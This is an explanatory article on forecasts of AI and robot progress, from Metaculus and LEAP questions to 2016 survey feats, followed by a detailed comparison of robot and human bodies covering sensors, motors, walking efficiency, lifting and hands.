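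Critics also objected that the survey had no option below the slow scenario. That scenario had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030, although more slowly than most people and with occasional guidance. One of the report's authors replied that a respondent who expected no such robots could still choose the slow scenario as the "best matching" of the three. This is true, but it means a vote for the slow scenario can't be counted as a forecast that robots will load dishwashers.

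The AGI question of 2026 avoids the main fault because panelists give the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. Their answers still depend on what they believe about the panel as well as about AI. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will exist by 2100, but sees a one-in-six chance that the panel would fail to recognise it, should answer about 75%. Panelists could therefore be somewhat more confident in the technology than their 80% suggests, or somewhat less confident if they expect their colleagues to declare AGI too soon.

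### How the rules change the date

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told the Forecasting Research Institute how he forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. He read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize. The institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the expert median of 20.4%, and 80% for 2040, for which Murphy and colleagues report an expert median of 60%.

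An AI-generated solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, was announced in September 2026. Even if the proof is correct and a journal published it at once, the waiting period would prevent the Clay institute from recognising it before the autumn of 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no". Mayland will score well on that question because he read the rules, regardless of his views on AI.

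Rules affect physical forecasts too. LEAP asked what percentage of ride-hailing trips in the United States would be in driverless cars that operate within a defined area (SAE Level 4). The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year.

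Mayland thought the experts had underestimated how much work it would take to expand city by city, with new regulations in each, and how many vehicles companies would have to build. His question measures adoption, so a small share in 2027 would not show that the cars drive badly. But someone can look up the answer, which is rare for forecasts about machines in the physical world.

### General AI on Metaculus

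Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions on general AI. The earlier one is about a system that forecasters usually call "weakly general". It must pass four tests, none of them physical: holding a convincing typed conversation, working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, doing well on a school mathematics exam and learning an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must pass all four, so a bundle of specialised programs does not qualify.

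The rules in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* allow as proof either a direct demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. On 26 July 2026 the forecast was 23 August 2028.

The other question asks about the "first general AI system". In July the forecast was October 2032, one month later than in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March, when there were about 1,800 forecasters. Its conversation test is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, describes a two-hour exchange of text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

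This question includes a physical test. Given written instructions and suitable robotic hardware, the system has to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. Such a kit has many small parts, some of which hide others once in place, so an early mistake may go unnoticed for hours. But the rules set no limit on cost or speed, and one successful build is enough. A system could therefore pass using expensive arms bolted to a laboratory bench and still be no use for work such as plumbing.

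Metaculus forecasters put the second milestone about four years after the first. Its other tests are mostly harder too, so the model car doesn't account for the whole gap. If those tests alone would be passed no sooner than August 2028, which seems likely, the car adds at most about four years. It adds less if forecasters think the two-hour conversation will be the main obstacle. A version of the question without the car would show how much the physical test matters.

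Manifold's traders, using the same criteria, give an expected year of 2036, four years later than Metaculus. Part of this difference may arise because Metaculus reports a median and Manifold an average, and a few very late dates raise an average but not a median. If 2028, 2032 and 2060 were equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the average 2040. Manifold's market also has few participants.

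Both Metaculus dates are much earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI, partly because the tests differ. A system can pass an exam, hold a conversation and build one model car without being able to replace strong professionals in every office occupation, which LEAP's definition requires. The forecasts of October 2032 from Metaculus and 2050 from LEAP are therefore compatible.

### Questions about robots

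Metaculus also has questions about robots, though far fewer people answer them. In June 2026, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a forecast of 13 August 2030, from 19 forecasters. According to the page, the main difficulty is handling several parts at once with millimetre precision. However, computer parts are standardised, so a robot that has learned to fit one memory module has learned most of what it needs to fit the next.

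A robot that can build a computer is probably close to being able to build a model car. The forecast date for such a robot is two years earlier than the one for general AI, even though the robot must also be on sale. If the two groups of forecasters thought alike, this would suggest that manual skill is not the main reason the general AI forecast is as late as 2032. The evidence is weak because one group had only 19 people.

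The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* concerns a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Its 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that such a robot will be available by then. According to factors listed on the question page, some humanoid robots already cost less than $20,000, so most of the remaining doubt must be about the learning. A robot could meet these conditions and still do its new tasks slowly or occasionally drop a plate, so the high probability is compatible with a low one for robots that do housework as well as people.

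Professional forecasters disagree about what such machines will do to jobs. In comments on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger called it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky described humanoids as still experimental, because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy and have poor perception and dexterity. Yann Riviere pointed out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots, however good each one was. Metzger and Riviere could both be right, because companies can sell competent robots years before factories have built millions of them.

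### Three feats from 2016

Most of these forecasts fall due after 2026, so only older ones can show how physical forecasts have turned out. The 2016 AI Impacts survey has had the longest time to be tested. It included three physical feats with fairly exact conditions. The table gives the median estimate of when each would have a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Feat | Estimate in 2016 | Approximate date |
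|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 5.6 years | Early 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 11.8 years | Spring 2028 |

Only about 30 people answered each of these questions. Their estimates concern what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, so a public demonstration can prove a forecast right. Without one, the forecast could still be right, because well-funded laboratories may not have been interested in a task involving LEGO.

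**Laundry.** By early 2022, no robot could keep up with shop staff at folding laundry. Robots have since become much more reliable at manual tasks. In Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), the company Generalist claims success rates high enough for production on a broad range of manual skills. This is the company's own figure, and reliability is only part of what the 2016 wording requires. A robot that folds 99 shirts out of 100 but takes a minute over each is still slower than the employee. There appears to be no timed comparison with shop staff that uses the usual mixture of garments and judges the quality of the folds.

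The LEGO item is difficult because the robot must be able to build any set in full from its booklet, including sets it has never seen. A robot that builds one set its engineers chose, or copies a small arrangement of bricks, does not meet the condition, and neither does a machine built specially for LEGO. Large sets have thousands of pieces. If a robot places each brick correctly 99% of the time, its chance of placing 1,000 bricks without a mistake is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To have a 90% chance, it would have to average no more than roughly one mistake in 9,500 bricks.

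People make more mistakes than that, but they notice when a piece doesn't fit, take it off and try again. A robot that could do the same would not need such extreme accuracy, but it would need to see the error and pull two bricks apart without wrecking the rest of the model. Robots have yet to show this general ability to recover on arbitrary sets, which was forecast for late 2024.

Of the forecast feats, robots have come closest to winning the 5-kilometre road race, and the forecast date is still more than a year away. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, faster than any person has. An elite runner near the world record needs about 12 minutes 50 seconds for 5 kilometres on the road, and would take 54 minutes to run a half-marathon at that pace. The robot's average speed was therefore already high enough for the shorter race.

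On a strict reading, the feat still requires a 5-kilometre race on city streets against the fastest human runners. By AI Impacts' standard of feasibility, however, a leading laboratory seems to have nothing left to invent. Disputes are more likely to be about human help, because the item specifies a two-legged body but not whether staff may follow the robot, repair it or take over the controls.

### Early or late

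Of the three forecasts, the two that depend on hands were too early, and the one that depends on legs looks about two years too late. This is very little evidence of bias, because an even-odds date should pass without the event half the time. If all three forecasts were well calibrated and independent, there would be a 50% chance that two or more of the feats missed their dates. The two manual feats also provide less evidence than two independent cases would, because better robot hands and better learning methods would help with both.

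Respondents seem to have found progress slower than they expected, since by 2023 they predicted later dates for most of the tasks on the 2016 list. Most of those tasks involved software, however, so slow progress in robotics can't be the only reason for the change.

More recent evidence points the other way, at least among people who watch robots closely. Scientific American interviewed one specialist who had thought home robots were at least 15 years away but shortened his estimate after seeing new results. He was surprised, for example, by a robot that spread peanut butter on bread. It didn't need to feel how hard it was pressing, because it could judge the force by watching the knife push down and crush the bread. His new forecast hasn't been tested yet, so no one knows whether it is better than his old one.

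Such revisions may rest on more than a few impressive videos. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* found that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a robot foundation model, which is trained on broad data before it learns a particular job. Engineers used to train a separate system for each task. If the newer method keeps working, progress on one manual task should carry over to others, and dates that respondents set with the old method in mind could be too late.

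In software, the 2026 wave of LEAP suggests that experts expected too little progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the longest software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. Experts predicted that the best figure by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that by 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours.

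An error in forecasting software is little evidence about progress in robot hands, so it gives little reason to correct the robot dates by the same amount. Forecasts of an "automated coder", a system that could take over programming from a company's engineers, are also little help in dating robots. Such a system might design a better gripper or write a better controller, but somebody would still have to build the robot and test whether it can fold a shirt.

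## Humans and robots compared, part by part and as wholes

Forecasts about physical work depend partly on how good people think robots already are, and engineers can measure how good they actually are. The fullest attempt, *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann, 2023), reviews published figures for robots that might one day work in homes, hospitals and offices. It first compares parts, such as cameras with eyes and motors with muscles, and then compares whole robots with people at tasks such as walking, climbing stairs and carrying boxes. Most of the parts outperformed their human counterparts, but most of the whole robots did worse than people. All of the robots existed by 2021, so some of these results are now out of date.

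### The robots and the reference man

Out of thousands of service robots, Riener and colleagues kept 27 that could in principle work in places built for people. Each robot had to have legs, because wheels alone work poorly on stairs and rough ground. It had to fit through a door and stand at least half a metre tall, so that with an added arm it could reach a table. It also had to have sensors and enough power to open a door, and to run quietly without exhaust fumes. Twenty-two of the robots have two legs and five have four. Three of the 27 also have wheels at the ends of their legs. Most were laboratory machines, and 12 date from before 2010.

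The human in the comparison is a man aged 20 to 30 who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, a standard that radiation-protection experts defined in 1974. Shoes and glasses count as part of the person, but a bicycle does not. Riener and colleagues estimate that an average adult can walk for about 8 hours or jog for about 1 hour without a rest.

### Dividing by size

A bigger machine can easily be stronger than a person, so Riener and colleagues *normalise* their figures by dividing each result by a measure such as mass, height or power consumption. They also plot speed against how long the robot can operate. On each graph they draw a straight line through the human's result, and a robot above the line does better for its size than the human.

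A person who weighs 70 kg and walks at 1.4 m/s manages 0.02 m/s per kilogram. By that measure, a 35 kg robot matches a person at 0.7 m/s, which seems reasonable. Riener and colleagues warn that the comparison is reliable only near human size, and their graphs mark the range from a small woman to a large man. A 12 kg toddler, for example, would match an adult at 0.24 m/s, but exceeding that speed would not mean she walked better than the adult. Some of the robots that do well are far outside the marked range. Flame, which does about as well as a person for its mass, weighs only around 16 kg, so it needed to walk at just 0.32 m/s.

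Dividing speed by height also favours small robots. A walking body swings over its leg like an upside-down pendulum, so its natural speed grows with the square root of leg length. A robot with legs a quarter as long as a person's should walk half as fast, at 0.7 m/s, but when speed is divided by height, it needs only 0.35 m/s to match a person. *Bipedal robotic walking control derived from analysis of human locomotion* reports that a small robot, RunBot III, covered 1.2 leg lengths per second, which is 83% of the human figure of about 1.45. If its legs were a quarter of human length, its result under the pendulum rule would be only 41% of a person's.

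The strength needed for lifting depends on the cross-section of a muscle or piston, while weight depends on volume. If engineers doubled every dimension of a robot that lifts half its own weight, it would be four times as strong but eight times as heavy, so it could lift only a quarter of its weight. Neo1, a hydraulic humanoid, stands about four metres tall and weighs 1.2 tonnes. OKDIARIO's *China está enseñando en Shanghái un robot hidráulico* (2026) reports the manufacturer's claim that it can hold 500 kg, which nobody has independently checked. That is 42% of its weight, a better result for a robot this large than for one of human size.

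However strong a small robot is for its size, it is no use to a traveller if it can't lift a 20-kilogram suitcase.

### Eyes and cameras

The human eyeball weighs about 7.5 grams and uses less than 10 milliwatts. At the centre of its view, it can separate details one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart, and in office lighting it detects flicker up to about 65 times a second. Ordinary digital cameras can beat it on both sharpness and speed. The fastest cameras take a million frames a second, but weigh about 8 kg and use 300 watts.

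Riener and colleagues credit the eye with 576 megapixels, but this figure may be misleading. Covering the eye's whole field of view at one pixel per arcminute would take only about 78 megapixels, and the eye sees sharply only near the centre of that field.

Conventional cameras have traditionally done worse than the eye in scenes that contain both bright light and deep shadow. The eye can handle a brightness ratio of about a million to one within a scene, while a high-quality conventional camera can handle about a thousand to one. *Event cameras* have closed this gap, with a ratio of more than a million to one. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness at that spot changes, so a still background produces almost no data. Event cameras register changes within microseconds, and most of the chips use about 10 milliwatts. With a processor attached, the total is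 nearer 100 milliwatts, although the eye's power figure also leaves out the brain that interprets what it sees.

Robots are clearly better than humans at judging the distance of faraway objects. Riener and colleagues estimate that a person's two eyes can distinguish depths about 25 cm apart at 10 metres. A portable lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is precise to 8 cm at up to 240 metres. But the eyes' error grows with the square of the distance, so the same estimate gives 2.5 mm at one metre. Lightweight depth cameras have an uncertainty of about 1.5 mm at that range, plus a bias of 2 to 5 mm. So humans and robots judge distance about equally well at arm's length, where hands handle objects.

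No single camera has all of these advantages. The fastest camera is heavy, and an event camera needs a conventional one beside it to capture a full range of colour. To beat the eye at everything, a robot would have to carry several devices. That may still be practical, because a robot needs only a few cameras, compared with dozens of motors.

### Skin and touch sensors

Riener and colleagues give the human fingertip a touch resolution of 1.8 mm and report artificial sensors that locate a contact to within 0.1 mm. These figures measure different abilities, so they do not show an eighteenfold lead. Resolution is the smallest gap at which two contacts can be felt as separate, while localisation is how precisely a sensor can place a single contact. Localisation can be much finer than the spacing of the sensing elements because the sensor can compare how strongly neighbouring elements respond.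 *The TacTip Family* describes a soft sensor that improved localisation 40-fold this way.

Human touch can also make finer distinctions than the spacing of its receptors would suggest, an ability that *SuperTac*, a paper on tactile data, calls "hyperacuity". A fair test would compare the artificial sensor's 0.1 mm with how precisely a person can locate one touch, or the human 1.8 mm with the smallest gap at which an artificial sensor can tell two touches apart.

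The resolution of human touch is uncertain too. *Recent Progress in Technologies for Tactile Sensors* puts the fingertip's resolution at 1 mm, and *A Novel Inverse Solution of Contact Force* puts the hand's at about 1.6 mm. According to *Tactile-Sensing Technologies*, a fingertip has 3,000 touch receptors, on average 0.4 mm apart, and matching them is hard because sensors and wiring take up space.

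Some newer robot hands come closer to human touch. The Chinese company Unitree offers optional hands for its H2 Plus humanoid with more than 1,000 tactile pixels on each fingertip. If those pixels were independent and covered 3 square centimetres, they would be about 0.55 mm apart, which is finer than any of the resolutions given for human fingertips. That density is unusual. *MIDAS Hand* (Ramos and Hong, 2026) describes a research hand that other laboratories can copy, which has 283 touch points in total. Even a robot with excellent fingertips usually has little feeling elsewhere, whereas a person can close a drawer with a hip and feel when it sticks.

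*SuperTac* still rates artificial touch below human touch in resolution and efficiency. One reason is that a sensor with more sensing points takes longer to read, so finer detail often means slower updates. Isolated artificial sensors outperform human touch on some measurements, but the evidence does not support the review's statement that artificial touch can "easily" outperform all the human values.

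Robots are more clearly ahead in sensing their own posture. Standard joint sensors measure angles to within arcseconds, and an inertial measurement unit, the counterpart of the inner ear, measures tilt to within 0.6°. These sensors are small and light and need little power, so a robot can carry them without giving up much else.

### Motors and muscles

Engineers often compare motors by *power density*, the mechanical power they deliver per kilogram. Riener and colleagues collected the following figures. A megapascal (MPa) is a force of one newton per square millimetre.

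| Actuator | Power density | Force per area | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human muscle, sustained | 50 W/kg | 0.1 MPa | 40% |
| Human muscle, peak | 100–400 W/kg | 0.35 MPa | not given separately |
| Electric motor | 312 W/kg | depends on gearing | up to 96% |
| Hydraulic cylinder | 817 W/kg | 20–30 MPa | 53% |
| Air-driven artificial muscle | 350 W/kg | 0.7–1.2 MPa | up to 49% |
| Shape-memory alloy | 50,000 W/kg | 200 MPa | 1–10% |

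High power density alone evidently doesn't make a good artificial muscle. Shape-memory alloys, which are metals that change shape when heated, have a thousand times the power density of muscle, but they waste at least 90% of the energy they receive, and nobody had successfully used them in a human-sized robot with many joints.

The electric motor delivers about six times as much power per kilogram as muscle can sustain, but less than muscle can produce in a short burst. Active cooling roughly doubles the motor's figure. The hydraulic cylinder delivers 16 times as much power per kilogram as sustained muscle and twice as much as the highest muscle peak.

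All of these figures for machines are for the actuator alone. They exclude the battery, gearbox, cooling system, sensors and cables, and for hydraulics also the pump and the tank. An electric motor spins too fast to drive a robot's knee directly, so it needs gears, and a robot has to carry its power supply to travel far.

One kilogram of motor delivers 312 watts, so its lead over muscle's sustained 50 W/kg would disappear if the whole system weighed 312 ÷ 50, or about 6.2 kg. The accessories would make up 5.2 kg of that. Suppose that each kilogram of motor needs only a 1 kg gearbox and 1.5 kg of battery, cooling and cables. The system then delivers 312 ÷ 3.5, or about 89 W/kg, which is more than muscle's sustained power but less than even the lowest peak figure. It is hard to say whether real robots are better or worse than this hypothetical one, because researchers seldom report how much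 the accessories weigh.

Counting only the muscle's own weight is not quite fair either. That weight includes a small store of chemical fuel, which Riener and colleagues count in the human's favour, but it leaves out the heart and lungs, without which the muscle would soon stop working. Only a comparison between a whole person and a whole robot includes everything on both sides.

The efficiency figures have a similar weakness. The 96% figure for electric motors excludes the transmission and comes from a study in a journal of irrigation and drainage engineering. A motor in a robot's leg has to start, stop and reverse with every step, so it will usually do worse. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) compared simulated people and robots making the same movements, including jumping and squatting. Averaged over 20 subjects and four tasks, human muscles were 3.3 times as efficient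 as the robot's actuators. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more efficient motors make a more efficient robot, because the simulations left out contact forces and a robot that copies a person may be moving in a way that doesn't suit its body.

### Bones and joints

A human joint has a friction coefficient of about 0.003, compared with 0.002 for a ball bearing and around 0.16 for lubricated steel on steel. Robot joints can turn through a full circle, which no human joint can do. Carbon composites and titanium are stiffer and harder to break than bone, but the review's measurements don't account for bone's ability to repair itself.

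The human skeleton still has more *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways its joints can move, than robots do. A door hinge has one, and a shoulder has at least three. Riener and colleagues use a simplified model of the body with 155. Honda's humanoid Asimo has 57, the most of any robot they counted, and Atlas, built by the American company Boston Dynamics, had 28. Extra degrees of freedom let a person reach the same cup in many ways, such as around the back of a chair without spilling it.

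These robot figures are out of date. According to Boston Dynamics' *atlas spec sheet* (2026), the current electric Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, twice as many as its hydraulic predecessor. Unitree's H2 Plus has 31 in its body and 22 in each optional hand, for a total of 75. That is nearly half the number in the human model, compared with about a third for the older figures. The exact fraction means little because the human count depends on the model used. Models of the knee alone have from one to six degrees of freedom.

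### The energy cost of walking

People naturally walk at about 1.4 m/s. Relative to their mass or height, many of the two-legged robots in the review were slower than people, several were about as fast, and one, Cassie, was clearly faster, as were three of the four-legged robots. All the battery-powered robots did worse than people once Riener and colleagues took operating time into account.

The most useful measure of walking efficiency is the *cost of transport*, the energy used divided by weight times distance:

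cost of transport = E / (m × g × d) = P / (m × g × v).

Here E is energy, m is mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d is distance. The second form, with power P and speed v, follows because energy is power times time and distance is speed times time. The result has no units, and lower is better.

Riener and colleagues assume that a 70-kilogram person uses 450 watts to walk at 1.4 m/s, including the energy the body turns into heat. The cost of transport is therefore

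450 / (70 × 9.81 × 1.4) ≈ 0.47.

So the energy the person uses to walk one metre would be enough to lift their own body 47 cm. Cassie weighs 31 kg and uses about 200 watts at 1 m/s, which gives

200 / (31 × 9.81 × 1) ≈ 0.66.

Cassie needs about 40% more energy than the person to move each kilogram the same distance. That comparison assumes the person uses 450 watts, the top of the review's range for human walking. At the bottom of the range, 300 watts, the person's cost of transport is 0.31 and Cassie's is more than twice as high.

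The other walking robots with published figures have much higher costs of transport. The review lists 1.35 for Walk-Man, 1.5 for Durus and 2 for Asimo. Low power use alone doesn't make a robot an efficient walker. Durus uses 350 watts, less than the person, but its cost of transport is three times as high because it moves less weight or moves it more slowly.

Another reason for Cassie's good result is that it is little more than a pair of legs. It has no torso, arms or head, which together make up roughly two thirds of a person's weight. Cassie's makers later added a trunk and arms to create Digit, which can pick things up but is heavier, at 42 to 48 kg, and slower, with a top walking speed of 1.5 m/s compared with Cassie's 2.1 m/s. The review gives no cost of transport for Digit, so we can't tell how much of Cassie's efficiency it kept.

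A robot's cost of transport depends on which power is counted. The 2026 paper *X2-N* reports two measurements of a humanoid walking at 0.6 m/s. The robot's joints produced 35 watts of mechanical power, which gives a cost of transport of 0.28, apparently better than a person's 0.47. But the robot drew 128 watts of electrical power, which gives 1.00, about twice the person's figure. The electrical figure is the right one to compare with the person's, because the person's 450 watts also include energy lost as heat.

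This difference is easy to miss when comparing papers. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports a cost of transport of 0.665 for a simulated humanoid walking at 1 m/s. This is almost the same as Cassie's figure, but the paper's formula counts only mechanical work at the joints. If human muscle is 40% efficient, the person's mechanical figure could be at most about 0.19. The same humanoid's cost of transport was 0.326 on inline skates, though a person would also save energy by skating.

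Better control can reduce the energy a robot uses to walk without any change to its body. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a new way of training the walking controller on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Combined with a method that encourages natural-looking movement, it cut the cost of transport by 16.3% for walking forwards and 17% for walking sideways. A cut of that size would lower Cassie's cost of transport from 0.66 to about 0.55, which is still above the person's 0.47.

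### Running, stairs and posture

The review's findings on running are the most out of date. An average young adult can jog at about 3.06 m/s, and the Atlas of 2021 reached 2.5 m/s. The four-legged MIT Cheetah ran at 6.1 m/s with a cost of transport of 0.52, close to a person's, but it had no way to handle objects. No robot in the review could keep up with a human sprinter. Unitree now lists the speed of its two-legged H1 as 3.3 m/s, and the robot that ran the Beijing half-marathon was faster.

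The average person takes 1.3 steps per second on stairs. Riener and colleagues estimated the robots' speeds from public videos because nobody had published measurements. In one video, the four-legged Spot climbs seven steps in about seven seconds. They count Spot as outperforming people, but at about one step per second it is slower than the average person, so this can only be true on a measure that adjusts for its size.

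Robots are good at holding still. Riener told IMechE's magazine that a robot balancing on one leg can simply stiffen its joints, while a person wobbles and uses more energy. With brakes, a robot can hold a pose almost indefinitely. But humanoids change position more slowly than people, and few can lie down, kneel, squat and get up again as people do. The small humanoid iCub crawls at an estimated 0.03 m/s, whereas people can crawl at up to 1.47 m/s. Another humanoid swam at 0.12 m/s, about an eighth of an average swimmer's speed.

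### Lifting

Swiss guidelines recommend that workers carry no more than 10 to 25 kg, depending on age and sex. In the review, Atlas carried 5 kg boxes and a German humanoid called Toro had a payload of 10 kg. Handle could carry 45 kg, but only while rolling on its wheels.

Boston Dynamics now says the electric Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly, 30 kg for sustained work and 20 kg with one hand. The robot weighs 90 kg, so its sustained load is a third of its weight. That is close to the upper Swiss limit, which is 36% of the reference man's weight. However, the Swiss limit is set for safe work, and a trained person can lift far more. The Atlas figure is a manufacturer's specification.

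Other recent humanoids are weaker than Atlas. Unitree's H2 Plus weighs about 70 kg, and the company rates its arms for 7 kg, with a peak of 15 kg. A 75 kg Korean research robot can lift up to 20 kg and push objects of up to 35 kg, according to UA.NEWS's *A humanoid robot capable of coordinating its entire body*. Atlas therefore shows what the best new design is meant to do, and 30 kg is not typical.

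### Hands

The human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom. The best hand on a complete humanoid in the review was iCub's, with nine. The Shadow Hand had 20, but hands of that kind were usually mounted on a fixed frame instead of a walking robot. A common count assigns six of the human hand's 27 to movement at the wrist, which leaves 21 for the fingers and thumb. By that count, the 22-degree hands that Unitree offers for the H2 Plus have about as many degrees of freedom as human fingers and thumbs.

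A robot hand's joints can also move about as far as a human hand's. In the prototype that *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes, the thumb's joints have a combined range of 365°, compared with 302° for a human thumb. Each of the other fingers has 230° to 240°, slightly less than a human finger's 247° to 252°.

Strength is harder to fit into the same space. Riener and colleagues put the force of a man's fist at more than 484 newtons. The H2 Plus hand grips with 150 newtons and weighs 1.3 kg. Unitree's lighter Dex5-S hand has 22 degrees of freedom and weighs about 620 grams. It can support 2 kg at most and about 1 kg in continuous work, according to adn Noticias' *Mano robótica de Unitree logra algo que parecía imposible* (2026). The company showed it handling scissors and a lemon, but a full shopping bag would be too heavy for it.

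The H2 Plus hand is also rated for a payload of 30 kg, more than four times what the robot's arm can carry in normal use. Anyone judging by the hand alone would greatly overestimate what the robot can pick up.

Until recently, researchers often judged robotic hands by properties such as the number of joints. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Katzschmann, 2026) instead measured how well hands performed a set of grasping and turning tasks. People operated the hands remotely, and performance improved as the hands went from 2 to 16 degrees of freedom. So extra joints are useful when a person controls them, but the experiment couldn't show whether a robot could use them on its own.

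Control was already a large part of the problem in 2023. Riener and colleagues thought the biggest difference between humans and robots in manipulation was arguably in understanding what objects are and how they behave when pushed or squeezed. Industrial arms already moved rigid objects faster than people, but robots were far behind with cloth and other soft materials. The da Vinci surgical robot is accurate to about 1 mm, comparable with a surgeon's hand, but it weighs 545 kg and a surgeon controls it.

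### Whether parts really win and wholes really lose

The review's figures are less one-sided than Assembly, a trade magazine, suggested when it reported that technical components "always" did better than human ones. Robots clearly lead in measuring joint angles and long distances, and their bearings and structural materials are at least as good as ours. But their lead in touch depends partly on comparing unlike quantities, and their lead in power density shrinks or disappears when a robot has to carry everything its motors need.

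The method also gives parts an advantage over whole robots. Riener and colleagues could pick the best device for each property of a part, such as one camera for speed and another for dynamic range, but a whole robot has to use one set of parts for everything. The parts were also newer. Some of the touch sensors date from 2021, while Asimo and Toyota's running robot date from 2000. Some of the difference between parts and whole robots therefore comes from the time between inventing a sensor and using it in a robot.

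If the robots in the review lagged behind humans only because they were old, newer ones should have caught up everywhere. The table compares the review's figures with manufacturers' figures for some later machines.

| Measure | Human | Best or typical robot in the review | Later robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom, whole body | 155 in a simplified model | 57 (Asimo) | 75 (H2 Plus with hands) |
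| Degrees of freedom, one hand | About 27, including the wrist | 9 (iCub) | 22 (H2 Plus) |
| Speed on legs | 3.06 m/s for a jogger | 2.5 m/s (Atlas, 2021) | 3.3 m/s (H1) |
| Load carried | 10–25 kg under Swiss guidelines | 5 kg (Atlas, 2021) | 30 kg sustained (Atlas, 2026) |
| Cost of transport, walking | 0.31–0.47 | 0.66 (Cassie) | 1.00 (X2-N) |

Robots have made their largest gains in speed, strength and number of joints. The new figures show no such gain in the energy efficiency of walking, although they come from a single robot, X2-N, which walked slowly. Atlas operates for four hours on a battery, half as long as the person in the review can walk. None of these figures measures skill with unfamiliar objects, which the review describes as the larger gap.

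Riener and colleagues have one good argument that weight and energy can't explain everything. A robot on a cable can leave its battery, pump and much of its cooling on the floor, so if weight and energy were the only obstacles, tethered humanoids should already move better than athletes, and they don't come close. The argument would be stronger if more teams had tried this, since most of the robots in the review carried their own power, and a team that builds a tethered robot may have no interest in beating an athlete. Still, weight and energy can't be what keeps a robot from folding a shirt, because a cable wouldn't help it do that.

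## Why better parts do not add up to a better machine

Riener and colleagues found that robots' parts mostly outperform human ones, but that whole robots mostly do worse than humans. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in running. They use "running" for any movement on legs and judge it by range, agility and robustness, the ability to keep going when the ground changes or the body is damaged. They conclude that animals run better because their parts work together better.

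Even a robot that beats people on one measure can be very limited. Ranger, a walking robot from Cornell University, covered 65 km on a single battery charge, using half as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a walking person. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have made it fall.

### Five subsystems

Burden and colleagues divided runners into power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) gives the measurements behind the comparison.

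| Subsystem | Where engineering leads | Where biology leads |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Delivered power: 10.9 kW/kg for a battery, 1.2 for metabolism | Stored energy: 6.7 kWh/kg for fat, 0.2 for a battery |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is about 7 times as stiff and 6 times as strong as bone for its weight | None of the measures used |
| Actuation | Power: 1,000–10,000 W/kg for a bare motor, 50–350 for muscle | Peak torque: up to 133 N·m/kg for muscle, 14 for a motor without gears |
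| Sensing | Strain sensors detect deformations at least 1,000 times smaller | Number of touch and strain sensors |
| Control | Signals: about 0.1 ms across a robot's network, at least 8 ms down a human leg | 86 billion neurons in a human brain, 1 million on the largest chip compared |

Some of these figures differ between the article and its supplement, though biology is well ahead in both. In the article, fat stores 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery, and people have about 200,000 touch receptors. The supplement gives 33 times and 20,000.

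Burden and colleagues do not think biology's advantages explain most of the gap. Gears can make up for a motor's lack of torque. Nobody knows how many neurons running requires, but some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the article, Burden adds that fat's advantage disappears if the robot can stop to refuel.

The article names four obstacles to better integration. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't systematically improve a design. Parts impose trade-offs on one another, and combining them produces *emergent* behaviour that no single part has. Finally, there are too many combinations to try. A robot with 20 design choices and 10 options for each has 10²⁰ possible designs, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years to test them all.

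### Reasoning by elimination

Burden and colleagues argue by elimination that, since the differences between parts seem too small to explain the gap, engineers must not yet know how to "construct and control" a good whole from good parts. This argument works only if they measured the right properties of the parts. Burden concedes in his commentary that they may not have, because the measures they chose evidently don't predict how well the whole machine runs. For example, if muscle is useful largely because its force rises the moment something stretches it, a comparison of torque and power would miss this, and the animal's advantage would come from a better part.

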